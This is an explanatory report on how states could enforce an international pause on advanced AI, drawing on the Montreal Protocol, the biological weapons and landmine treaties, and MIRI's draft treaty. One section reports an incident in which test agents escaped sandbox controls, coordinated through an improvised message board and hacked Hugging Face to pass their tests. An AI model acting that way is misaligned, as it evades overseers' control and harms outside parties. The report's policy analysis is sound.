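# Enforcing an international pause on advanced AI: coordination between states and the lobbying for and against it

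## What an international pause on AI would require of states

An international pause on AI would be an agreement between states to temporarily halt the development of AI systems above a stated level, with conditions for resuming it. No such agreement exists at the end of 2026, but there have been several preliminary steps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group in California, has published a draft treaty. Legislators in Washington and London have introduced bills that would commit their governments to seeking a worldwide ban on the most powerful systems. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

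At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But the two governments whose companies lead the field have so far refused to slow it through regulation, as Nautilus noted in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

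### Pause, ban and pacing

Three different demands circulate, and the press often runs them together.

A pause is temporary, but proposals differ on when it would end. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a much longer pause. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that for perhaps ten years manufacturers would stop making chips capable of training new frontier models, and would make "inference-only" chips that can run existing models but are of no practical use for training. Under a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in Congress in September, advanced development would stop until a new federal regulator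 was running and had set rules for reviewing models, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

A ban on superintelligence, unlike a pause, is meant to be permanent. The same American bill contains such a ban, and *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, distinguishes it from the temporary pause. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI, a campaigning non-profit, and more than 70 MPs and peers have urged the prime minister to back such a ban and seek an international agreement, The Jakarta Post reported. Andrea Miotti, who heads ControlAI, argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning.

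Pacing means slowing the improvement of AI capabilities without stopping it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for it on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed him. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council that their companies would slow down if safety required it. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, replied in the same meeting that nobody should accept the companies' claim to be trapped in a race. "It is the product of choices," he said, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

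Many governments ask for none of the three. The Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched the most widely signed statement of the autumn, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, on 21 September. It asks for mandatory testing before deployment, common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. Its organisers chose not to request a slowdown or a pause, as InfoCom reported in *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026).

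In September President Trump suggested renaming AI "super intelligence", and his administration now uses that phrase, or "SI", for the whole technology. A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between Washington and Beijing is therefore about AI in general, and its name doesn't imply interest in a ban.

### The Hugging Face incident

Much of this activity followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, inside virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got round those controls, used a shared internal server as an improvised message board, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and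 data. No human directed them to do so. They were mostly looking for ways to pass their test, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. The company called the incident a "warning shot", but it had missed several earlier ones, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

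The model chiefly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a pause that applied only at the point of sale would have missed it. The first unsanctioned message dates from 12 May, almost ten weeks before the security alert that led OpenAI to discover what had happened, although one internal team had noticed some of the activity in late May. A foreign inspector enforcing a pause would have less access to the machines than OpenAI, which had full access.

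### Treaties, political commitments and supranational rules

A treaty binds the states that consent to it, usually after approval at home, and a state that breaks it breaks international law. A political commitment carries no legal duty. The Finnish and Norwegian call is a political commitment. It creates no agency, sets no technical threshold and does not make testing compulsory, as Hindustan Times explained in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it, according to the UN's technology envoy, cited in HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The United States and China were not among the original signatories. Some commitments are even less formal. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according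 to the US Treasury secretary, but no written statement from the talks included this, as VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

A supranational rule binds an organisation's members directly, without a separate decision by each member. The European Union can make such rules for its members. The nearest global equivalent is a decision of the UN Security Council, which the United States and China can each veto.

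Weak forms of a pause are popular because strong ones take longer to agree. In November 2026 states meeting in Geneva gave themselves until 2028 to "elaborate" on a possible accord on autonomous weapons, without committing to binding rules. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, complained that this was the 14th year of talks, and that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch argues that governments should not wait for a global agreement. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the United States could already restrain the leading companies by enforcing existing European law and laws against hacking,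 and by making developers liable. That would be faster and would not require an international agreement. But it would reach only companies within those jurisdictions, and making developers liable for damage would not prohibit them from building advanced AI.

### Four tasks of enforcement

Whatever its legal form, a pause would require states to define what is prohibited, detect violations, respond to them, and deal with states that do not join.

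The bills show how hard superintelligence is to define. In Sanders and Casar's summary, it includes any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that a developer could easily modify to do so. On a generous reading of "broad range", that might cover systems already on sale. The definition also covers systems able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity. The British bill's test is whether a system could damage national security by neutralising or circumventing human authorities, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. All these tests depend on what a system can do, which nobody can measure with confidence until it has been built. A training threshold avoids this problem by limiting the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, which inspectors can estimate in advance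 from the chips and the running time. But better methods extract more capability from the same number of operations, so the limit would have to fall over time.

Detection depends on physical equipment. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres full of specialised chips, most of which come from a handful of companies. The inference-only proposal relies on this concentrated supply. It would move much of the policing from thousands of computing jobs to a few factories, though someone would still have to account for the training-capable chips already installed.

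Under the American bill, individuals who violate the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. Such penalties work inside a country, but if a government breaks the agreement, other governments can only impose sanctions, restrict trade, publicly expose the violation or leave the agreement themselves.

States that stay out can undermine a pause. At a November protest outside OpenAI's headquarters, the former software engineer Zack M. Davis argued that if Anthropic or the United States stopped alone, OpenAI or China would pull ahead. The protesters therefore wanted a binding treaty between Washington and Beijing, as HeadTopics reported in *Manifestations Stop The AI Race*. Governments can pressure outsiders. The American bill lists export controls as one instrument. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, has argued that companies should have to accept the principles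 of his Paris Call for AI Security before they get market access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

### When a state keeps an agreement

The four tasks come together in a simple condition. Let G be what a state expects to gain from a secret breach, p the probability that the others detect it, S the penalty they would then impose, and E the expected loss from their abandoning the agreement. The state has reason to comply as long as

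G < p × S + E.

The other states can react only to a breach they know about, so E also depends on detection. It equals p × q × V, where q is the chance that they leave the agreement if they detect the breach, and V is the loss to the cheating state if the agreement collapses.

In this example, which uses invented numbers in arbitrary units, the penalty is 40, the state would lose 80 from a collapse, and there is an even chance that the others leave after discovering a breach.

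| Case | Gain from breach (G) | Chance of detection (p) | Expected penalty (p × S) | Expected loss from collapse (E) | Total expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 0.50 | 20 | 20 | 40 | Complies |
| Larger gain | 50 | 0.50 | 20 | 20 | 40 | Cheats |
| Weaker detection | 30 | 0.25 | 10 | 10 | 20 | Cheats |

If a state would gain 30 by breaking the pause, it does better to comply once the chance of detection exceeds 37.5%. For a gain of 50, the threshold is 62.5%. If the gain is above 80, no inspection can make compliance the better choice, because even a state certain to be caught would lose less than it gained.

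This is why people who agree about chips and inspectors can still disagree about whether a pause is enforceable. A government will put G very high if it expects the first superintelligent system to bring lasting military and economic dominance. If it expects such a system to escape its makers' control, it will put G near zero or below, and would need little policing. If a breach delivered a decisive lead before anyone noticed, other states might no longer be able to punish it, and S would fall towards zero however severe the threatened punishment.

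The condition assumes that a state acts as a single, self-interested decision-maker. The political scientist Robert Putnam gave reasons to doubt this in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). His main case is the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus of 1% of national product, Japan promised to try for 7% growth, and President Carter promised to lift controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. West Germany and Japan had irreversibly enacted their parts more than six months before Carter decided to lift the controls. Pure self-interest would have led him to renege, but he kept his promise, which Putnam attributes to the serious political and diplomatic damage that breaking it would have done. The example is only partly encouraging for a pause, because everybody can see whether oil prices have risen, while a training run can be secret.

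### Putnam's two-level game

Putnam describes international negotiation as a game played at two levels at once. At Level I, governments bargain with one another. At Level II, each has to get the result approved at home. He calls this approval ratification, and it can come from any ministry, industry, trade union or army whose cooperation the deal needs, as well as from a parliamentary vote. Any of these groups can also block the deal. The idea therefore applies to governments that are not democracies. In 1930 the military had a special say over Japan's ratification of the London Naval Treaty.

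A country's win-set is the set of all agreements that would win approval at home. A deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap, and since both sides must approve the identical text, neither legislature can amend it without reopening the talks. Larger win-sets make agreement more likely. But a small win-set can help in bargaining, because a negotiator can say that people at home would never accept further concessions. American officials did this in the Panama Canal negotiations, reminding the Panamanians that the treaty needed the votes of 67 senators.

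A small win-set also raises the risk of what Putnam calls involuntary defection, in which a government means to keep its promise but cannot win approval for it at home. The compliance condition leaves this risk out. Inspections and penalties are meant to deter voluntary defection, in which a government cheats because it benefits from cheating, but they do little about the involuntary kind. If a president signed a pause in good faith and the Senate rejected it, the other side would be left without a ratified agreement.

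Lobbying matters because it changes a state's win-set, the range of deals its legislature would accept. Companies that fear a halt try to shrink that range, and campaigners try to widen it. Foreign pressure can help the campaigners. At the Bonn summit, a faction inside each government already wanted the policy foreigners demanded but was too weak to win alone. American negotiators occasionally invited their counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports. Putnam judges that the deal needed both the foreign pressure and the domestic factions.

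Suppose, again with invented numbers, that negotiators rank possible pause agreements from 0 to 10 by how intrusive the inspections are. Country A's legislature will approve nothing below 4 because it distrusts the other side. Country B's legislature will approve nothing above 6 because its companies want to protect their secrets. Any deal from 4 to 6 can pass. If B's companies lobby their legislature to lower its limit to 5, a deal is still possible, but A loses the chance of inspections stricter than 5. If the limit falls to 3, no deal is possible. With a limit of 5, there is also a risk that inspections will be too weak. If detection is likely enough to meet the compliance condition only at 5.5 or above, both countries can ratify an agreement that at least one of them will have reason to break.

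## Three older treaties: ozone, biological weapons and landmines

States have agreed before to give up whole classes of chemicals and weapons. Nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which ended most production of ozone-depleting chemicals, and compliance has been close to complete. Nearly every country has also joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, ran a vast secret biological weapons programme for most of the next twenty years. Campaigners and medium-sized states secured the Mine Ban Convention of 1997 without the United States, Russia or China, and five European members left it in the winter of 2025–26. The three treaties differ in how much a state could gain by cheating or leaving, and in how easily other states would notice cheating.

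### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases once common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. They drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of this in 1974. The Montreal Protocol originally required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s and gave developing countries ten more years. Later revisions turned the cut into a complete phase-out. By 2000 the treaty had 170 parties, according to *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000).

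The limits apply to consumption as well as production. The original text, which Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1990), keeps in its treaty series, defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A party therefore could not meet its target by closing a factory and importing the same gas.

The treaty also restricts trade with non-parties. Parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later revisions also banned exports to them. A state outside the treaty could escape the ban only by showing that it met the treaty's limits. The restrictions also cover products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators. The economist Scott Barrett explains in Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009) that negotiators considered adding goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and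 dropped the idea when experts judged it unworkable.

The protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven parties that accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. A group of small consumers therefore could not have brought it into force alone. It took effect on 1 January 1989.

China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first, since rich countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer ones the "agreed incremental costs" of complying, such as the extra expense of refitting a refrigerator factory. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 donors had contributed more than $2.5 billion, according to Barrett's account for Policy Exchange.

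### Barrett on self-enforcing treaties

Nobody can force a country to join a treaty, and members can leave. If the others protect the ozone layer, each country is better off enjoying the result without contributing, as Barrett explains in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that it is in each state's own interest to join and comply.

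Barrett argues that Montreal's trade restrictions achieved this. The fund kept developing countries from losing by joining, while the restrictions penalised any country that stayed out. The threat of restrictions was credible because the parties feared that production would move to non-parties (leakage), which gave them their own reason to shut out those goods. As a result, they never had to impose the restrictions. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) gives a similar example from trade law. After the World Trade Organization ruled against American steel tariffs, the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in 2003, shortly before the European ones were due to begin.

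A trade restriction pressures outsiders only if enough countries have joined, so a minimum participation clause can help. In this example, with invented numbers, each of 20 countries gains 1 from every country with which it trades the restricted goods. Members and outsiders don't trade these goods with each other. Giving up CFCs costs a member 6. The example ignores the benefit of a healthier ozone layer, which members and outsiders share.

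| Members | A member stays | A member leaves | An outsider stays out | An outsider joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 14 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| 20 | 13 | 0 | – | – |

With 10 members, the treaty unravels because each member would do better outside it. With 14, members want to stay and outsiders want to join, so the treaty grows until it includes every country. If the treaty takes effect only after 14 countries have ratified it, countries can commit without the risk of being bound by a treaty with too few members.

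The clause would do little on its own. If members could trade freely with outsiders, a country would save 6 by staying out however many others had joined. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change also needed many ratifications to take effect, and Barrett concludes that this did little to change behaviour. Kyoto's penalty for non-compliance was weak too. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, but could avoid this by threatening not to take part in that period.

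Barrett concedes that Montreal had unusually favourable conditions. Ozone loss harmed every country, and replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap. The companies that made CFCs were also best placed to develop and sell the substitutes.

### DuPont's change of position

DuPont, an American company and the world's largest CFC producer, resisted regulation for more than a decade. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. Around 1980, when no new regulation was expected, it cut back its search for substitutes. But in September 1986 it supported an international limit on emissions.

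DuPont still opposed a phase-out. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

The timing suggests that the science mattered, but so did the market. Substitutes cost more than CFCs and would sell widely only if the law removed CFCs from the market. US-only rules would have left DuPont exposed to foreign competitors. A treaty bound most of them too, so DuPont could support protecting the ozone layer and still have a future in refrigerants.

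### The CFC-11 emissions

CFC-11 was widely used to make insulating foam. By 2010 every party was supposed to have stopped producing it for ordinary uses, leaving only a slow leak from old buildings and appliances. But in 2018 scientists led by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that its concentration in the air had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as in the previous decade. They calculated that global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, probably because someone was making it again.

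Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, located much of the source. Stations outside Asia recorded signals consistent with falling emissions in their regions, but the spikes recorded when polluted air passed over Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan had grown since 2012. The team used weather data to simulate how plumes would have travelled to the two stations. The results pointed mainly to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei and their surroundings, according to the scientists' account in Dialogue Earth, *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

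Annual emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. That was 40 to 60% of the estimated global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The measurements could not show which industry was responsible. Earlier investigations by journalists and campaigners had pointed to foam manufacturers, and the Chinese authorities had already closed some illegal plants, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*.

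*A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) used data from the same two stations. It estimated that eastern China's emissions had fallen to 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes a year by 2019, below their average of about 7,200 tonnes before the rise.

Scientists in neighbouring countries found a violation without entering China or asking its permission, and the emissions fell without trade sanctions. But the study that located the increase came about six years after it began, and the stations' data did not account for roughly half of the global increase. A six-year delay matters less for a gas that does its damage over decades than it would for AI, where several generations of models could be developed in that time.

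### CFCs and AI

The trade measures are the part of the Montreal Protocol that would be easiest to apply to AI. A few producers make most advanced chips, as was the case with CFCs in the 1980s, and a group of states that included the main suppliers could refuse to sell to countries that didn't join a pause. By Barrett's reasoning, the fear that AI work would move to those countries could make the group's threat more credible.

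Detection is harder for AI, because a training run releases no gas for a foreign station to measure. A large data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but neither shows whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers with an old one.

Substitutes could divide the industry. If a treaty replaced training chips with the inference-only chips that some researchers have proposed, chipmakers would be in a position similar to DuPont's, because they could sell the replacements. A company whose business depends on having the most capable model has no such substitute to sell. It might earn more from its existing models if rivals also had to stop, but it would give up the larger profits it expects from later ones.

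CFCs also had no military value, so hardly any government thought its survival might depend on secretly making more refrigerant.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Legality therefore depends on purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but may not use the same equipment to grow it for bombs.

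The treaty created no inspectorate and required no declarations. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Western governments accepted this partly because they thought they were giving up little. President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, after his advisers judged that these weapons added little to the country's nuclear arsenal.

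Soviet leaders drew a different conclusion. In the early 1970s they set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that worked on anthrax, plague and other diseases under cover of civilian research. Tens of thousands of people worked in the wider weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The United States challenged this account the following year, but some prominent Western scientists found it plausible, and nobody had the right to inspect the site.

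People who knew about the programme revealed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the site, physical evidence that existed only because of an accident.

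### The failed verification protocol

In 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add verification. The 2001 draft, about 200 pages long, would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain industrial plants. A new international agency would have visited some declared sites at random and investigated suspected violations at short notice.

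On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said further changes could not make it acceptable. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch determined cheats but would put American biodefence work and confidential business information at risk. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectorate.

American drug companies had lobbied against random visits for years. They feared that an inspector could learn a valuable process from a sample or the layout of a plant, and that a routine visit might make a company look suspicious to the public. Their trade association, PhRMA, preferred investigations based on specific evidence. Supporters of the protocol replied that practice visits in Britain and elsewhere had protected commercial secrets, and that a host could cover sensitive equipment and limit samples. This arrangement, known as managed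 access, also reduces what inspectors can verify.

It is hard to know how much industry's opposition changed the outcome. The Bush administration had its own objections, including the need to protect secret biodefence projects, and might have rejected the draft even without lobbying. Still, the companies' stance made Senate ratification less likely. In the 1990s, by contrast, the American chemical industry had helped design the inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention and urged the Senate to ratify it. That treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with non-parties, so American manufacturers would have lost business if the United States had stayed out.

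AI inspectors would face both of the problems that defeated the biological protocol. The same chips can do permitted and forbidden work, and the machines an inspector needs to examine hold a company's most valuable secrets, including its trained models. AI is easier to inspect in that frontier training needs very large installations, while a biological weapons laboratory can fit inside an ordinary research institute. There are also far fewer organisations that can train a leading model than laboratories that can grow dangerous bacteria, though better training methods could erode this advantage.

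The countries' judgements of military value are a worse sign for AI. Nixon could give up biological weapons because the United States had nuclear weapons as a substitute. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons but still wanted both. Governments that expect advanced AI to decide future wars have no obvious substitute for it. Without inspections, they would probably fail the compliance condition, and each would have to assume that its rivals would too.

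### The Mine Ban Convention

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) traces the campaign for the treaty to 1992, when the group co-founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The coalition brought together human rights groups, aid workers and people who cleared mines, and could show governments how mines kept maiming civilians long after a war ended.

Governments first tried to restrict landmines by tightening an existing convention on conventional weapons, where any state could block consensus. In May 1996 they agreed only to new limits on how armies could use mines. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting every state to return by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. Canada, Austria, Norway, South Africa and other medium-sized states then negotiated outside the usual UN forum. At the final talks in Oslo, a two-thirds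 majority could settle disputes, so no single country had a veto. The United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, and the other states refused.

On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Treaty on landmines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The treaty could take effect once any 40 states had ratified it, and did so in 1999. A rule like the Montreal Protocol's, which counted states' shares of world consumption, could have let the large military powers delay the treaty indefinitely.

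The Mine Ban Treaty has still achieved a great deal. Ninety-four countries have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and 32 have cleared all known minefields from their territory since 1999, according to Human Rights Watch. The treaty may also have influenced countries that never joined. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) notes that the United States stopped producing new anti-personnel mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred them only to Ukraine, in 2024. That restraint was a policy choice, so a later administration could reverse it. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the geographic limits on American use.

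### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Russia's neighbours had joined the landmine treaty even though Russia had not. In March 2025, three years into Russia's full-scale war against Ukraine, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving, and Finland followed. The ministers said their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" to defend NATO's eastern flank, according to JURIST's *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns* (2025).

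A member must give six months' notice to leave the landmine treaty. The notice dates below come from Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025), and the dates withdrawals take effect come from MAG, a charity that clears mines.

| State | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
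| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Estonia gave its reasons in a note attached to its notice, which appears in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025). It said that security in the region had deteriorated significantly since it joined the treaty in 2004, that Russia's war posed an existential threat to neighbouring states, and that mines, combined with other weapons, could help slow an invasion. Estonia also promised to keep observing the laws of war and to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians.

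A state engaged in armed conflict when the six months end remains bound until the conflict is over. Estonia, which was at peace, could therefore leave, but Ukraine could not. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it would "suspend" the treaty during its war with Russia. The other parties rejected this at their meeting in December 2025, because the treaty does not allow suspension. According to Human Rights Watch, Ukraine has continued to make and use the mines, including some that drones can drop.

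The departing states faced few consequences for leaving. At least 22 parties expressed concern, and more than 80,000 Europeans signed a petition. Abramson reports that the parties recorded their "regret" at the December meeting, and that New Zealand, also speaking for several Latin American countries, complained that the wording was too weak. According to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028.

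The Mine Ban Treaty had 162 parties in November 2026. Lebanon, the newest, joined in May during an armed conflict, and the treaty took effect there on 1 November, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026) lists China, Russia, the United States, India and Israel among the 35 countries outside the treaty.

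### Landmines and AI

The Ottawa process appeals to advocates of a pause because it did not wait for the great powers. It worked for mines because much of the benefit was local. When a country clears its fields and stops laying mines, its own farmers are safer, whatever the United States or China does. A pause on AI without those two governments would leave the leading developers free to continue, and if one of them lost control of a dangerous system, people in countries that had joined would be exposed too. An agreement among medium-sized states could not halt frontier development by itself, but it could still build a norm or give them a common position from which to bargain over chips and market access.

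Mines are easier to monitor once they are in use, because deminers, doctors and journalists find the mines and their victims. The campaign's researchers have published an annual Landmine Monitor for 28 years without any power to carry out inspections. An equivalent for AI could collect reports from employees and outside researchers, but an unreleased model may have no victims to report until something goes wrong.

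The withdrawals also expose a weakness that inspections would not fix. The five states left because Russia, which had never joined, became more threatening and mines again seemed worth having, not because another party had cheated. Members of an AI pause might likewise leave if a country outside it made rapid progress. Six months' notice would give the others some time to react (the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three), but a state that had kept its training chips could use that time to prepare and restart as soon as the notice period ended. If the parties had dismantled those chips or replaced them with inference-only ones, a state that left would first have to rebuild its capacity, which would be much harder for advanced chips than for mines.

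## The draft treaty to halt superintelligence

In November 2025 MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement that covers all four tasks of enforcement. It has fifteen articles and a commentary that traces most of them to older treaties and laws. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 presents the text as an agreement between those two countries because they are well ahead of the rest in AI. Other countries would join later.

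Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and do not expect anyone to sign soon. When they republished the proposal in the IASEAI conference proceedings in July 2026, they still wrote that the political will did not exist.

The agreement would have unlimited duration, and its articles contain no conditions for lifting the restrictions. The accompanying paper suggests some, including a record of researchers solving problems of alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, over several years. The authors think this could take decades. They intend a pause, but a government that signed the current text would be accepting something closer to a ban.

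### The prohibition and the training limits

Article I forbids each party to develop or deploy superintelligence, to let anyone in its jurisdiction do so, or to permit activities that "materially advance" toward it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so the article also presumes that any unauthorised AI development above the agreement's limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. An inspector would therefore only have to show that a training run exceeded those limits.

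The main limits are numbers of arithmetic operations.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

Post-training is further training of a finished model. The draft counts any new training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released many of them for anyone to download. No treaty could recall those copies, but the lower limit on post-training would stop people from improving them much.

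The ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is below what companies already use to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about three times that much computation, and MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had taken more than ten times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody can predict how much computation would make a model dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same computation. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent, since it obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Under the draft treaty, companies could keep running their existing models but could not train new ones with as much computation.

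A developer planning a medium-sized training run would have to report it in advance, with all the code, all the data and an estimate of the computation. The run could use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, so either country could block a run at a university in France or India. The coalition could grant exemptions for activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above the ceiling.

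### Registering the chips

Inspectors can enforce a limit on training only if they know where the chips are. Article V therefore requires each party to put every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. The treaty measures computing power in units of the H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia. A cluster is covered if it has more computing power than 16 H100s and its chips are in one place, exchange data faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no households.

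Parties would have 120 days to find these clusters and give the coalition a register of their locations, types and serial numbers. They would update the register every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and permission. Even broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a shared facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

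Existing chips would be the hardest to track. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China despite export controls. New chips are easier to track because their production depends on so few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines they require. Article VI would put monitors in the factories and halt production wherever monitoring was impossible. The coalition could also cap annual output, so that no party could stockpile chips, leave the treaty, and race ahead.

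### How long an unregistered cluster would need

The largest cluster exempt from registration has 16 H100s. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format and about 1,980 trillion in a less precise 8-bit format. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the paper assumes that half of this capacity does useful work.

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.584 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

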